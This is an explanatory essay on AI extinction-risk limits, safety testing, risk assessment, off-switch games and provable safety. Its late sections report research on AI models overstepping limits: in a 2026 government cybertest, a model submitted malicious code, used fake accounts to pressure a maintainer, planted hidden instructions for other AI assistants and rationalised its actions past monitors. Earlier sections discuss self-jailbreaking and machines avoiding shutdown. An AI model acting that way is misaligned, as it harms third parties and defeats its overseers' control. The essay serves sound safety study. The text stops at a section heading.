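Suppose that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 10 per cent risk of extinction, and that ten years of safety research would cut this to 1 per cent. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die during the delay. Lowering the risk by 9 percentage points would save an average of 720 million of the world's 8 billion people. Waiting would therefore save slightly more lives than launching now, even if an early superintelligence would have prevented every death during the delay.

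The table applies Jones's and Bostrom's formulas to this choice. Jones's results are in units of well-being and Bostrom's are in years of life per person, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. The last column gives the best launch date if the risk falls by about a fifth each year.

| Method | Launch now at 10% | Launch in ten years at 1% | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones, logarithmic | 495 | 509 | 5 years |
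| Jones, γ = 2 | 308 | 333 | 12 years |
| Jones, logarithmic, longer lives | 760 | 751 | 3 years |
| Jones, γ = 2, longer lives | 412 | 428 | 6 years |
| Bostrom, 2.5% of people die each year | 1,260 | 1,088 | under 3 months |
| Bostrom, 0.75% of people die each year | 1,260 | 1,295 | 5 years |

Waiting ten years beats launching now in four of the six rows. With γ = 2 and no gain in lifespan, launching now is even worse than never building the AI, which scores 325.

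Under Bostrom's assumptions, it is best to launch almost at once, but those assumptions overstate how many people would die during a delay. He models an average remaining life of 40 years by assuming that 2.5 per cent of people die every year, starting immediately. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75 per cent of the world's population per year, because most people are still far from old age. With this lower death rate, the best delay in his model rises from under three months to more than five years.

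The result also depends on whether the delay makes AI safer. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military programmes, or let computing power build up for a sudden and more dangerous leap later. If ten years of research only halved the risk, to 5 per cent, launching now would be better than waiting the full ten years in both versions of his calculation.

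Somebody who counts future generations would wait longer. For them, waiting is worthwhile as long as each extra year reduces the risk from AI by more than the chance that something else wipes out humanity that year. If those other dangers add up to 1 per cent per century, the best delay is about 24 years, by which time the risk from AI would be about one in 2,300.

Russell's limit rules out both options, because a 1 per cent risk in the year of launch is still a million times too high. If the risk kept falling tenfold every decade, it would take 70 years to reach one in 100 million, and most people alive today would be dead by then. Häggström would want the public to decide whether to wait that long.

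## Whether so small a risk can be demonstrated

If a government adopted Russell's limit, every developer of a powerful AI system would have to show that the system's risk of causing human extinction is below one in 100 million per year. The developer could test the system, calculate the risk from the ways it might fail, or combine both kinds of evidence in a written argument. Russell says that nobody can show this for today's models.

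### Testing

The most direct evidence is a long record without failures. As with the house by the river, the chance of getting through *n* years at an annual risk of *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that survives is about

*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 20 is roughly 3. A record of 300 years shows that the annual risk is at most about one in 100. To get down to one in 100 million, the record has to cover about 300 million years, which is longer than the time since the first dinosaurs. ChatGPT has been public for four years, and humanity's survival over those years rules out, by itself, only annual risks above about 53 per cent.

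Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a computer system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years. The risk of extinction can't be tested this way at all, because there is only one humanity.

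A developer can test for something milder, such as attempts to break out of a sealed computer, and can run many trials quickly. Butler and Finelli found a case where fast testing works. If a system receives only one input a month and each trial takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. AI systems are at the other extreme, and their heavy use gives the developer more data but also creates more opportunities for failure. If people have a billion conversations a day with them, the chance that a given conversation leads to extinction has to be below about one in 37 quintillion to meet Russell's limit. A developer that tested a billion conversations a day would again need 300 million years to show this.

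Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar result by a different method. They showed that an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability should, after *t* hours without a failure, expect even odds of another *t* hours without one. By their formula, the chance of a failure in the next year, after *n* years without one, is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), so demonstrating Russell's limit would take 100 million years instead of 300 million. Anyone who wants to be that confident after a short test has to be almost as confident before it.

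A developer's good record with earlier products doesn't provide that confidence. If the last *n* products all met the required standard, Littlewood and Strigini put the next one's chance of meeting it at (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After 20 successes, the next product still has a one in 22 chance of failing to meet the standard. This calculation also assumes that someone could verify the first 20 successes.

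Repairing faults as they appear helps less and less, because the common faults show up first and the remaining ones are rare and take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli used the failure records of six programs to estimate how long it would take to find the last bug that mattered, and their estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

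### Calculating the risk from its parts

Nobody has run a reactor for a million years, so nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment to calculate the chance of a meltdown. They start with an initiating event, list the barriers that would have to fail before it became an accident, and multiply the probabilities. Take a plant that loses its outside electricity once every ten years and has three emergency generators, each of which fails to start one time in 100. (These are round numbers for illustration.) The pumps that cool the core stop only if all three generators fail:

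0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

This is one in ten million per year, the figure Russell has quoted for the best plants. By the 3 ÷ *n* formula, 300 successful starts are enough to show that a generator fails at most about one time in 100. So 900 trials and some records of power cuts can replace 30 million years of watching the plant.

The multiplication is valid only if the generators fail independently. Suppose a flood brings down the power lines and disables all three generators once in 10,000 years. The risk is then at least one in 10,000 per year, a thousand times the calculated figure, and a fourth generator in the same basement wouldn't help. Something similar happened at Fukushima in 2011, when an earthquake cut the plant's outside power and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. Engineers can add floods to the calculation once they have thought of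 them. But to support a total of one in ten million, they must show that all shared causes together are rarer than that, including causes nobody has thought of, and they can't show this by testing generators one at a time.

Software engineers have tried a similar backup by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Experiments found that the versions fail together more often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one team is likely to be hard for the others. According to Butler and Finelli, no practical experiment can establish independence at very low failure rates.

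Probabilistic risk assessment can be useful even when its final figure is doubtful. SaferAI recounts in *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that American regulators published the first such study of reactor safety in 1975, met intense criticism and partly rejected its findings in 1979. One adviser had asked at the outset, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" But the study had found that much of the danger came from seemingly minor events rather than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such minor events.

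### When the safety argument is wrong

A calculation also leaves out the chance that the calculation itself is mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this in a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the safety argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. A safety report can give only this one term. In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times what the report says.

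An error rate of one in 1,000 is a generous assumption. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as the best-known ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1 or 2 per cent of the time. In 1954 the Castle Bravo nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers had neglected the contribution of lithium-7. The collider at Brookhaven ran for five years before anyone noticed a gap in one of the main arguments for its safety.

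The table applies the formula to Russell's limit, assuming that a sound argument would prove the risk is zero. The figure of one in 100 for powerful AI corresponds to a risk of about 10 per cent over ten years. The other figures are illustrative.

| System and evidence | Chance that the evidence is flawed | Annual extinction risk if it is | Overall annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI, one argument | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
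| Powerful AI, two independent arguments | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| Translation program, one argument | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |

A single argument leaves the risk from powerful AI a thousand times over the limit, even if its conclusion is that there is no risk at all. A second argument can close the gap, provided it would still hold if the first failed. Physicists did something like this for the Large Hadron Collider, giving three successive arguments for why black holes would be harmless. But two arguments that rely on the same tests, or on the same theory of how an AI system works, can fail together, as the generators did.

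An error might also mean that the true risk is lower than the report's estimate. Ord and his co-authors reply that almost any other value would be higher than an estimate this close to zero. They accept that their own reasoning could be wrong, but argue that someone who gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being right should still raise the estimate in their example from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

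### Putting numbers on AI

SaferAI's work on cyberattacks, presented at AI Safety Connect Day, was one of the first attempts to calculate a risk from AI in this way. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks each makes per year, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is calculated by multiplying the chances of completing each step of the attack, such as getting into the network, gaining control of it and collecting files.

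One of the models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals lock a firm's data and demand payment. Without AI, the estimated damage is

10 groups × 200 attacks × 6.4 per cent × $0.8 million = $102 million a year

The researchers estimated what AI adds by asking nine cybersecurity experts, through a version of the Delphi method, how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve particular tasks from two tests of hacking skill. This took so much work that they did it only for the ransomware model. For the others, they used a language model to simulate five different experts.

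For ransomware with the best AI of late 2025, the simulated experts' most likely figure was $103 million, hardly more than without AI, but their 5th to 95th percentile range was $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. AI raised the expected damage in seven of the nine models. In the other two, the expected damage fell, partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because their ranges were narrower than those without AI, which lowered the average.

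The top of the ransomware range is about 200 times the bottom, even though ransomware is a familiar crime with records to check against. Scaling the model up to all similar gangs gives ransom payments of about $600 million a year, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted worldwide in 2024. Nobody can make such a check for extinction. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, and their method doesn't cover entirely new kinds of attack.

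A commenter on SaferAI's post doubted that the multiplication adds much. The commenter argued that the factors aren't independent, because more criminals will join in if attacks become very profitable, and firms will improve their defences if they lose too much money. The commenter would rather ask experts directly for the total damage. SaferAI accepted that independence is a limiting assumption, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that separate factors show where the risk comes from. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) raises the related difficulty that an attack on one system can spread to connected systems. For loss of control, the danger closest to Russell's concern, SaferAI is taking a more qualitative approach.

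Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why the nuclear method doesn't transfer easily. Engineers can estimate how often a power grid will fail by combining the failure rates of its generators, transformers and breakers, but they can't divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also discover ways around its safeguards that its designers never considered, so a monitor, an access control and an off switch might all fail for the same reason. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

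The proposal would keep much of the method, including the step-by-step tracing of how a system's abilities could lead to harm. Assessors would choose broad probability bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise figures, and write down their evidence and assumptions. This could help a regulator decide which dangers to tackle first. But it doesn't make Russell's limit easier to meet, because placing a system in the band below one in 100 million takes as much evidence as giving an exact figure.

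### Safety cases

A safety case presents the whole argument for a system's safety, with the evidence for each step. A developer might claim that its system won't help a novice make a biological weapon, then divide this into smaller claims, such as that the system refuses these requests, that filters catch the answers it should have refused, and that the company blocks users who keep trying. A regulator can then see which claim is weakest, which a single probability wouldn't show. Britain's Ministry of Defence has used this approach for software it buys.

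Researchers have been adapting safety cases to AI. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), cites an example safety case for safeguards against misuse, a proposal for cases about scheming (when an AI system secretly works against its developers), and a study of how much confidence such cases deserve. In practice, Murray and colleagues write, companies typically test whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and add safeguards if it has. A company can argue that a model below that level cannot cause the harm, but this argument weakens as models improve.

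Demonstrating so small a risk also depends on tests that may not predict what happens outside the laboratory. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted in Computer Weekly, describes an "evaluation gap" between benchmark results and real-world risk. In PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's information technology minister, whose government hosted the New Delhi summit, calls the world's risk management frameworks "still immature, with limited quantitative benchmarks".

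The problem that Ord and his co-authors identified also applies to safety cases. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim and should state their doubt formally. For a regulator that knows nothing about what would happen if the case were wrong, the cautious assumption is that disaster would be certain. The developer would then have to be more than 99.999999 per cent sure of its argument to meet Russell's limit.

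### The airline that breeds giant birds

Russell traces the difficulty to the way companies build AI. In a written statement for the US senator Chuck Schumer, he wrote that before deep learning took over, designers could usually predict how AI systems would behave. Training now consists of quintillions of small random adjustments to a network with billions or trillions of parameters. CHAI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023) reproduces his testimony that nobody knows the internal principles on which many of these systems operate, and that this causes "severe problems for safety and regulation".

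In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) illustrated the problem with an invented history of aviation. After the Wright brothers' first flights, the industry loses interest in machines and breeds larger and larger birds, until they have wingspans of 150 or 200 feet and can carry passengers. The breeders ask the Federal Aviation Administration to certify the birds. The agency replies that in all the tests the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, and tells the breeders to come back when they can prove the birds are safe. Instead, the breeders lobby Congress to get rid of the regulations.

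According to Stellar Moments, when Russell told the story again in January 2026, the companies in it said they couldn't offer guarantees because they didn't know how the birds worked. They also disclaimed liability for the passengers.

Russell's bird comparison captures why risk assessment fails, since a breeder can select for good behaviour without a list of parts and failure rates. It describes the evidence less well, because his birds obviously fail their tests, whereas people already use AI systems every day and mostly come to no harm. A closer parallel would be birds that have carried millions of passengers, have bitten a few for reasons nobody understands, and get bigger every year. Their safety record would be real evidence about the present birds, but much weaker evidence about the larger ones that follow.

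### Whether an unprovable limit is a ban

If developers must prove that they meet the limit, and nobody can prove it for a large neural network, then the limit bans powerful systems of that kind. Russell acknowledged this at the January session, when he suggested that training "a giant black box with 10 trillion parameters" may not be feasible if it can't support the guarantees people need. By his account, the companies tell governments that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so there must be none. He answered that people wouldn't accept this argument for nuclear power stations, medicines, buildings or aeroplanes. In 2024 he said that the companies had chosen a technology about which "it's impossible to make high confidence statements", and that this was their problem, not the human race's.

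A common objection is that such a strict limit would prohibit almost everything, because nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and his co-authors reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies instead that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The limit need not ban all AI. The translation program in the table, for example, is very unlikely to kill everyone even if its safety argument is wrong, so an ordinary argument is enough. The limit is impossible to meet only for systems that could plausibly cause extinction if their safety argument failed.

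Aviation is a harder case for Russell because its regulators don't demand this kind of proof for software. Littlewood and Strigini note that the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours excludes software faults. Aviation authorities have instead required software developers to follow prescribed practices, including very thorough testing of the code. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommended statistical testing for critical software but recognised that it could hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. If regulators treated AI as they treat flight software, they would prescribe how companies build and test it, and a company could comply without proving that its risk was below a given number.

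Littlewood and Strigini think it unreasonable to exempt software when regulators put numbers on every other part of a system. But Ladkin (2005), a safety engineer, writes of claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate, "Best simply to give them up." A regulator who took this advice could set a looser limit that developers can show they meet, or refuse to license systems whose failure would be too terrible to allow one. Russell could add that engineers can read the code of a flight computer, and that its failure would bring down one aircraft at most.

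Regulators might also adopt a strict rule and not enforce it. On a World Economic Forum podcast in 2023, Russell said that some people interpreted newly announced Chinese regulations as a ban on large language models. Chinese companies have released many such models since, so the authorities evidently didn't apply the rules that strictly. A limit that no powerful system could meet would put any government under similar pressure not to enforce it, especially if its own companies were falling behind.

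Russell's main answer is that companies can build AI differently, from parts that engineers understand and can analyse as they would a power plant or an aeroplane. But in the 2024 talk, he admitted that his field was not ready to tell people to throw away ChatGPT and buy one of its systems instead, and that this was "still some distance away". Until such systems exist, a government that enforced his limit would be asking people to do without the most capable AI, without knowing when a replacement would be ready.

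## Building capable systems first and adding safety later

When Russell complained in New Delhi that companies build capable systems first and add safety later, he was drawing on a distinction he had made for years between making AI safe and making safe AI. It appears in the titles of his essay for UNESCO, *Make AI safe or make safe AI?*, and a December 2023 London Futurists podcast interview, *Don't try to make AI safe; instead, make safe AI*. To make AI safe, a company builds the most capable system it can, looks for dangerous behaviour, and tries to train it away or block it. The breeders of giant birds in his story take this approach. To make safe AI, engineers start from what the system must not do and accept only a design that lets them show it won't do those things.

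### The usual order of work

Developers start with pre-training, in which a neural network learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human writing. Pre-training gives the network most of its knowledge but does not teach it to produce helpful text rather than harmful text, so a network with only this training will continue a threatening letter as readily as a recipe.

Next, people compare pairs of the network's answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer adjusts the first network until it scores well with the second. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model a hundred times larger without the training. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Constitutional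 AI*, replaced many of the human ratings with written principles. The model criticises and revises its own answers using the principles, and an AI system judges which answers fit them better. Companies now also reward models for finishing long tasks, such as repairing a program.

Tests and filters come last in this approach. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training first, then safeguards that operate while people use the model, then monitoring of accounts after launch. Google also adds "AI control", meaning precautions that should hold even if the model misbehaves.

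Training on ratings and principles is meant to make the system itself safe. Tests only check whether the training worked, and filters catch some of what it missed. Russell objects that this training corrects the network's behaviour in the situations the developer happened to try, and nobody can tell what rule the network has learned from them. Two networks could give the same answers throughout training and behave quite differently afterwards. At a meeting in Paris in July 2024 he said, "I don't know how you stop these things from misbehaving." In *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, Chambers (2024) passed the remark on to a mailing list of safety engineers and complained that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of work on safety-critical systems.

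Later training can also weaken earlier safety training. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer describes a finding by Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach that they call self-jailbreaking. After harmless extra training in mathematics or programming, some models began to produce reasons for ignoring their restrictions. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, a model might reason that the question probably came from a security professional, though nothing in the request suggested it.

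Russell thinks the problem goes back further than neural networks, to what he calls the standard model of AI. *Safe AI* (Russell, 2023) describes it as judging a machine's intelligence by how well its actions can be expected to achieve its goals. Somebody has to supply the objective, and if it leaves out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage in pursuing it. In an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, Russell said the standard model had worked well in laboratories, where a robot could do little more than roll to the lift and greet a visitor. Outside the laboratory, it leads to what he calls the King Midas problem, after the king who got exactly what he asked for. He also regretted introducing the phrase "value alignment" in 2014, because people took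 it to mean that a machine must know exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable.

### A machine that doesn't know what people want

Russell's alternative does not require that knowledge. *AI and Uncertainty*, a magazine article, dates the idea to a winter evening in 2014, when he was riding the Paris Metro to a choir rehearsal and listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*. It struck him that machines should serve moments like this one, which nobody could write down as an objective, and that machines would have to work out with people what mattered as they went along.

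The formal version is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine try to maximise the same score. The score depends on the person's preferences, θ, which only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what the person does. Since the machine has no goal other than maximising the shared score, an objection from the person is useful information about θ.

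*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, uses this model to examine whether a machine would let a person switch it off. Suppose a machine that runs a household plans to sell an old piano. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the owner will be pleased, worth +10, and a 30 per cent chance that the piano has sentimental value and the owner will be upset, worth −20. It can sell the piano at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and let the owner decide whether to switch it off.

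| The machine's choice | Owner wants to sell (70%) | Owner doesn't (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at once | +10 | −20 | +1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and let the owner decide | +10 | 0 | +7 |

Waiting is the best choice by a wide margin. The owner lets the good sale go ahead and stops the bad one, so waiting beats selling at once by 0.3 × 20 = 6, the average harm that the off switch prevents. If *U* is the value of the action to the person and E means the average over the machine's uncertainty, the general result is

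E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of leaving the decision to a person who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone. The left side is larger whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action turning out well and some to it turning out badly. A machine with a fixed objective has no such reason to leave the switch alone, because being switched off would stop it from achieving the objective.

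### When the result fails

If the machine is certain that the owner wants to sell, it gains nothing by waiting, and even the slightest disadvantage to delay will make it go ahead. This is harmless if the machine is right, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) showed that a programming mistake in the machine's starting beliefs can leave it certain and wrong, in which case it may ignore an order to shut down. The same worry applies to a machine that has watched people for years and has little left to learn, if what it has learned is mistaken.

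The result also depends on people using the switch well. If the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e*, which is better than selling at once unless the owner is wrong more than 46 per cent of the time. But if the machine is 99 per cent sure that the owner wants to sell, an owner who is wrong more than about one time in 50 does worse than the machine would alone. So the more confident the machine is, the more competent people have to be for it to defer to them.

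Very high stakes have the opposite effect. If the 1 per cent case were a disaster worth −1,000,000, the machine would never act on its own. It would let a person decide only if that person decided wrongly less than about one time in 1,000, and otherwise it would switch itself off. Russell would want a machine to behave this way when the risk is catastrophic, but it can do so only if it recognises that the disaster is possible.

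Conitzer doubts that people could give a far more capable system any useful answer. He compares it to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner before the walk, but it has never been abroad, and even after the move it would understand little of what had happened. Garber and colleagues (2024), again including Russell, found a related problem in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. When the machine knows things that the person doesn't, it can sometimes do better for that person by avoiding shutdown, even if the person is perfectly rational. A machine that could see the piano was about to fall through the floor might reasonably ignore the switch, but the owner couldn't tell it from a malfunctioning one.

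### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very simple settings. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025), again including Russell, tried a larger one. They set their game in Minecraft, a block-building computer game, where the assistant must help a person build without being told which building the person has in mind. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, far too many to consider one by one.

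Their program trains a neural network to predict the person's next action and what the finished building will look like. It then searches through possible sequences of moves, much as chess and Go programs do, and uses those predictions to judge which moves would help. This assistant did better than assistants trained by ordinary reinforcement learning or by imitating people. When real people used it, they needed significantly fewer actions to finish their buildings.

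So uncertainty about goals doesn't have to make a machine useless, and the method can handle very many possible goals. But a Minecraft house is either finished or not, one person decides what it should be, and a misplaced block does no harm. A system that advises a government would have to deal with the conflicting wishes of millions of people, and many of its effects would appear years later. *AssistanceZero* also relies on a neural network, so the assistant's estimate of what the person wants comes from the same kind of black box that Russell objects to in language models. An assistance game gives the machine a better objective, but engineers still need a way to show that the machine pursues it.

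### Guaranteed Safe AI

Russell's research on that problem aims for systems that engineers can inspect. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, he describes a project with two Berkeley colleagues based on the idea that a general-purpose system must have knowledge and reason from it. The project's main tool is probabilistic programming, in which a program contains explicit assumptions about the world and the uncertainty of each one. An engineer could examine those assumptions one at a time.

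He also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024), which describes what a proof of safety would require. It would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect everything around it, and a specification, which defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification as long as the world model is correct. The proof may be probabilistic, showing for example that the chance of a forbidden outcome stays below a stated number, which is the kind of proof needed to show that a system meets Russell's limit of one in 100 million.

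Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that such guarantees are out of reach for the dangers that matter most. A mathematical proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it accurately. Proving a new molecule harmless, for instance, would require a far more detailed description of the human body than any that exists, plus accurate measurements of the particular bodies involved. Better AI might speed up the proofs but wouldn't supply the missing measurements.

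Defenders of the proposal can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of exact. It could allow for many possible reactions to the molecule, and the system could stop whenever events diverged from the model's predictions. This works best for narrow jobs, such as running a power grid, where engineers already have good models and know what a safe shutdown looks like. For a general-purpose assistant, a model cautious enough to be true might rule out nearly every action. The problem that Ord and his co-authors identified also remains, because the safety argument is flawed if the world model is incorrect, even when the proof is perfect.

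### The case for learning by release

OpenAI and Anthropic have both defended the order of work Russell criticises. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to powerful AI gives people, institutions and governments time to adapt, and that releasing successive systems lets a company correct its mistakes while the stakes are still low. OpenAI went further in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), saying that it now regards progress as continuous, with no single moment when everything changes, and that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

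Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) makes a similar argument about research. Some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, so people who refuse to build such systems can't study them. Anthropic expected safety methods to come from repeated experiments on real models and was sceptical that anyone could plan them all in advance. It also accepted that the problem might be insoluble, and said its job would then be to provide evidence of this and help stop the development of dangerous AI.

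The case for building capable systems first is stronger because the alternatives are weak. Russell conceded in 2024 that his field had nothing to offer in place of ChatGPT. One alternative, *AssistanceZero*, builds houses in Minecraft, while language models do much of the world's programming. If careful developers stopped to wait for provable designs, less careful ones would probably continue with neural networks, and some of the best safety researchers would have no current systems to work on.

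Learning from a mistake requires that someone notice it and that people survive it. The aviation industry could learn from crashes because each one left wreckage to study and other aircraft intact. If most of the danger from AI lies in the first system that can outwit its developers, earlier systems may give no comparable warning. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on its claim that progress is continuous. Whether that claim is true also determines whether Russell can validly compare a decade's risk with an annual limit.

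*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) sets out what the step-by-step approach would have to achieve. A developer first makes sure that a system follows instructions on "safe inputs", where it couldn't go rogue even if it tried, and that it isn't merely pretending. Because nobody can test the dangerous inputs in advance, the developer then studies how this behaviour carries over to new situations until there is good reason to expect it to hold on dangerous inputs too.

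There is some evidence that the approach works. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They found no confirmed case, though two of the models often refused to help with the research, which is a different problem. In autumn 2026, OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, because tests had shown it was deceptive and otherwise misaligned. "I think it's about time," Russell told The Information. A company that tests a model after training can evidently still decide not to release it.

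### A Claude model in a British test

The most detailed evidence on carry-over comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave several models an exercise that required them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, did so in nine of 43 runs.

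In the worst of these runs, Mythos 5 tried to get in through software that a stranger maintained. It submitted malicious code to the project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the episode in a simulation without internet access. Before letting the model continue, they edited its summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. Even with all 16 statements, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. When the researchers asked it separately, it usually answered that attacking would harm a real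 person and was out of bounds. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified the attack by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers on this point, it cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, and every one they observed favoured the conclusion that the attack was acceptable. They suspect that training rewarded reasoning that lets a task go ahead, whether or not the evidence supports that reasoning, but they had no access to the training process and call their own evidence indirect.

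This is close to what Russell predicted, because the safety training had worked for direct questions but failed during a long and difficult task. It is also a problem for his own proposal, because the off-switch result assumes that the machine's beliefs follow the evidence. If a machine convinces itself without good evidence that the owner wants the piano sold, it has no incentive to ask. Anyone who trains a neural network to play an assistance game would also have to prevent this kind of reasoning.

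Anthropic can make a better argument from its later models, which suggest that it learned quickly from a failure. In 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs. Among three newer Anthropic models, the rate was 1 per cent for Opus 5, 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. However, the newer models also suspected much more often that they were taking a safety test, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from this. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the reason. Even if the improvement is genuine, Opus 5.5's 300 runs without an attack rule out only an attack rate above about 1 per cent in scenarios of this kind.

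OpenAI's newer models delivered malicious code more often. GPT-5.5 never went as far as doing so, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7 per cent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32 per cent. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers. In most runs, the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave differently on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had wrongly made the same kind of claim about a real person.

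Anthropic had meanwhile searched about 481 million of its own transcripts for similar cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four incidents in which Claude models got into other people's systems, and no others as serious. That is about one in 120 million, but the rate is weak evidence of safety because the model probably had no opportunity to do this in most of those transcripts. When AISI gave Mythos 5 a hard target and an open connection, the model took unauthorised action in about one run in five.

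All these tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI add to their released products. Those safeguards might have stopped the attacks, so a defender of the usual approach can fairly say that only one of several layers failed. But another layer, monitoring, also looks unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have raised an alarm in one of the earlier incidents, because the model's written reasoning made its actions sound legitimate.

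### A penalty on written reasoning

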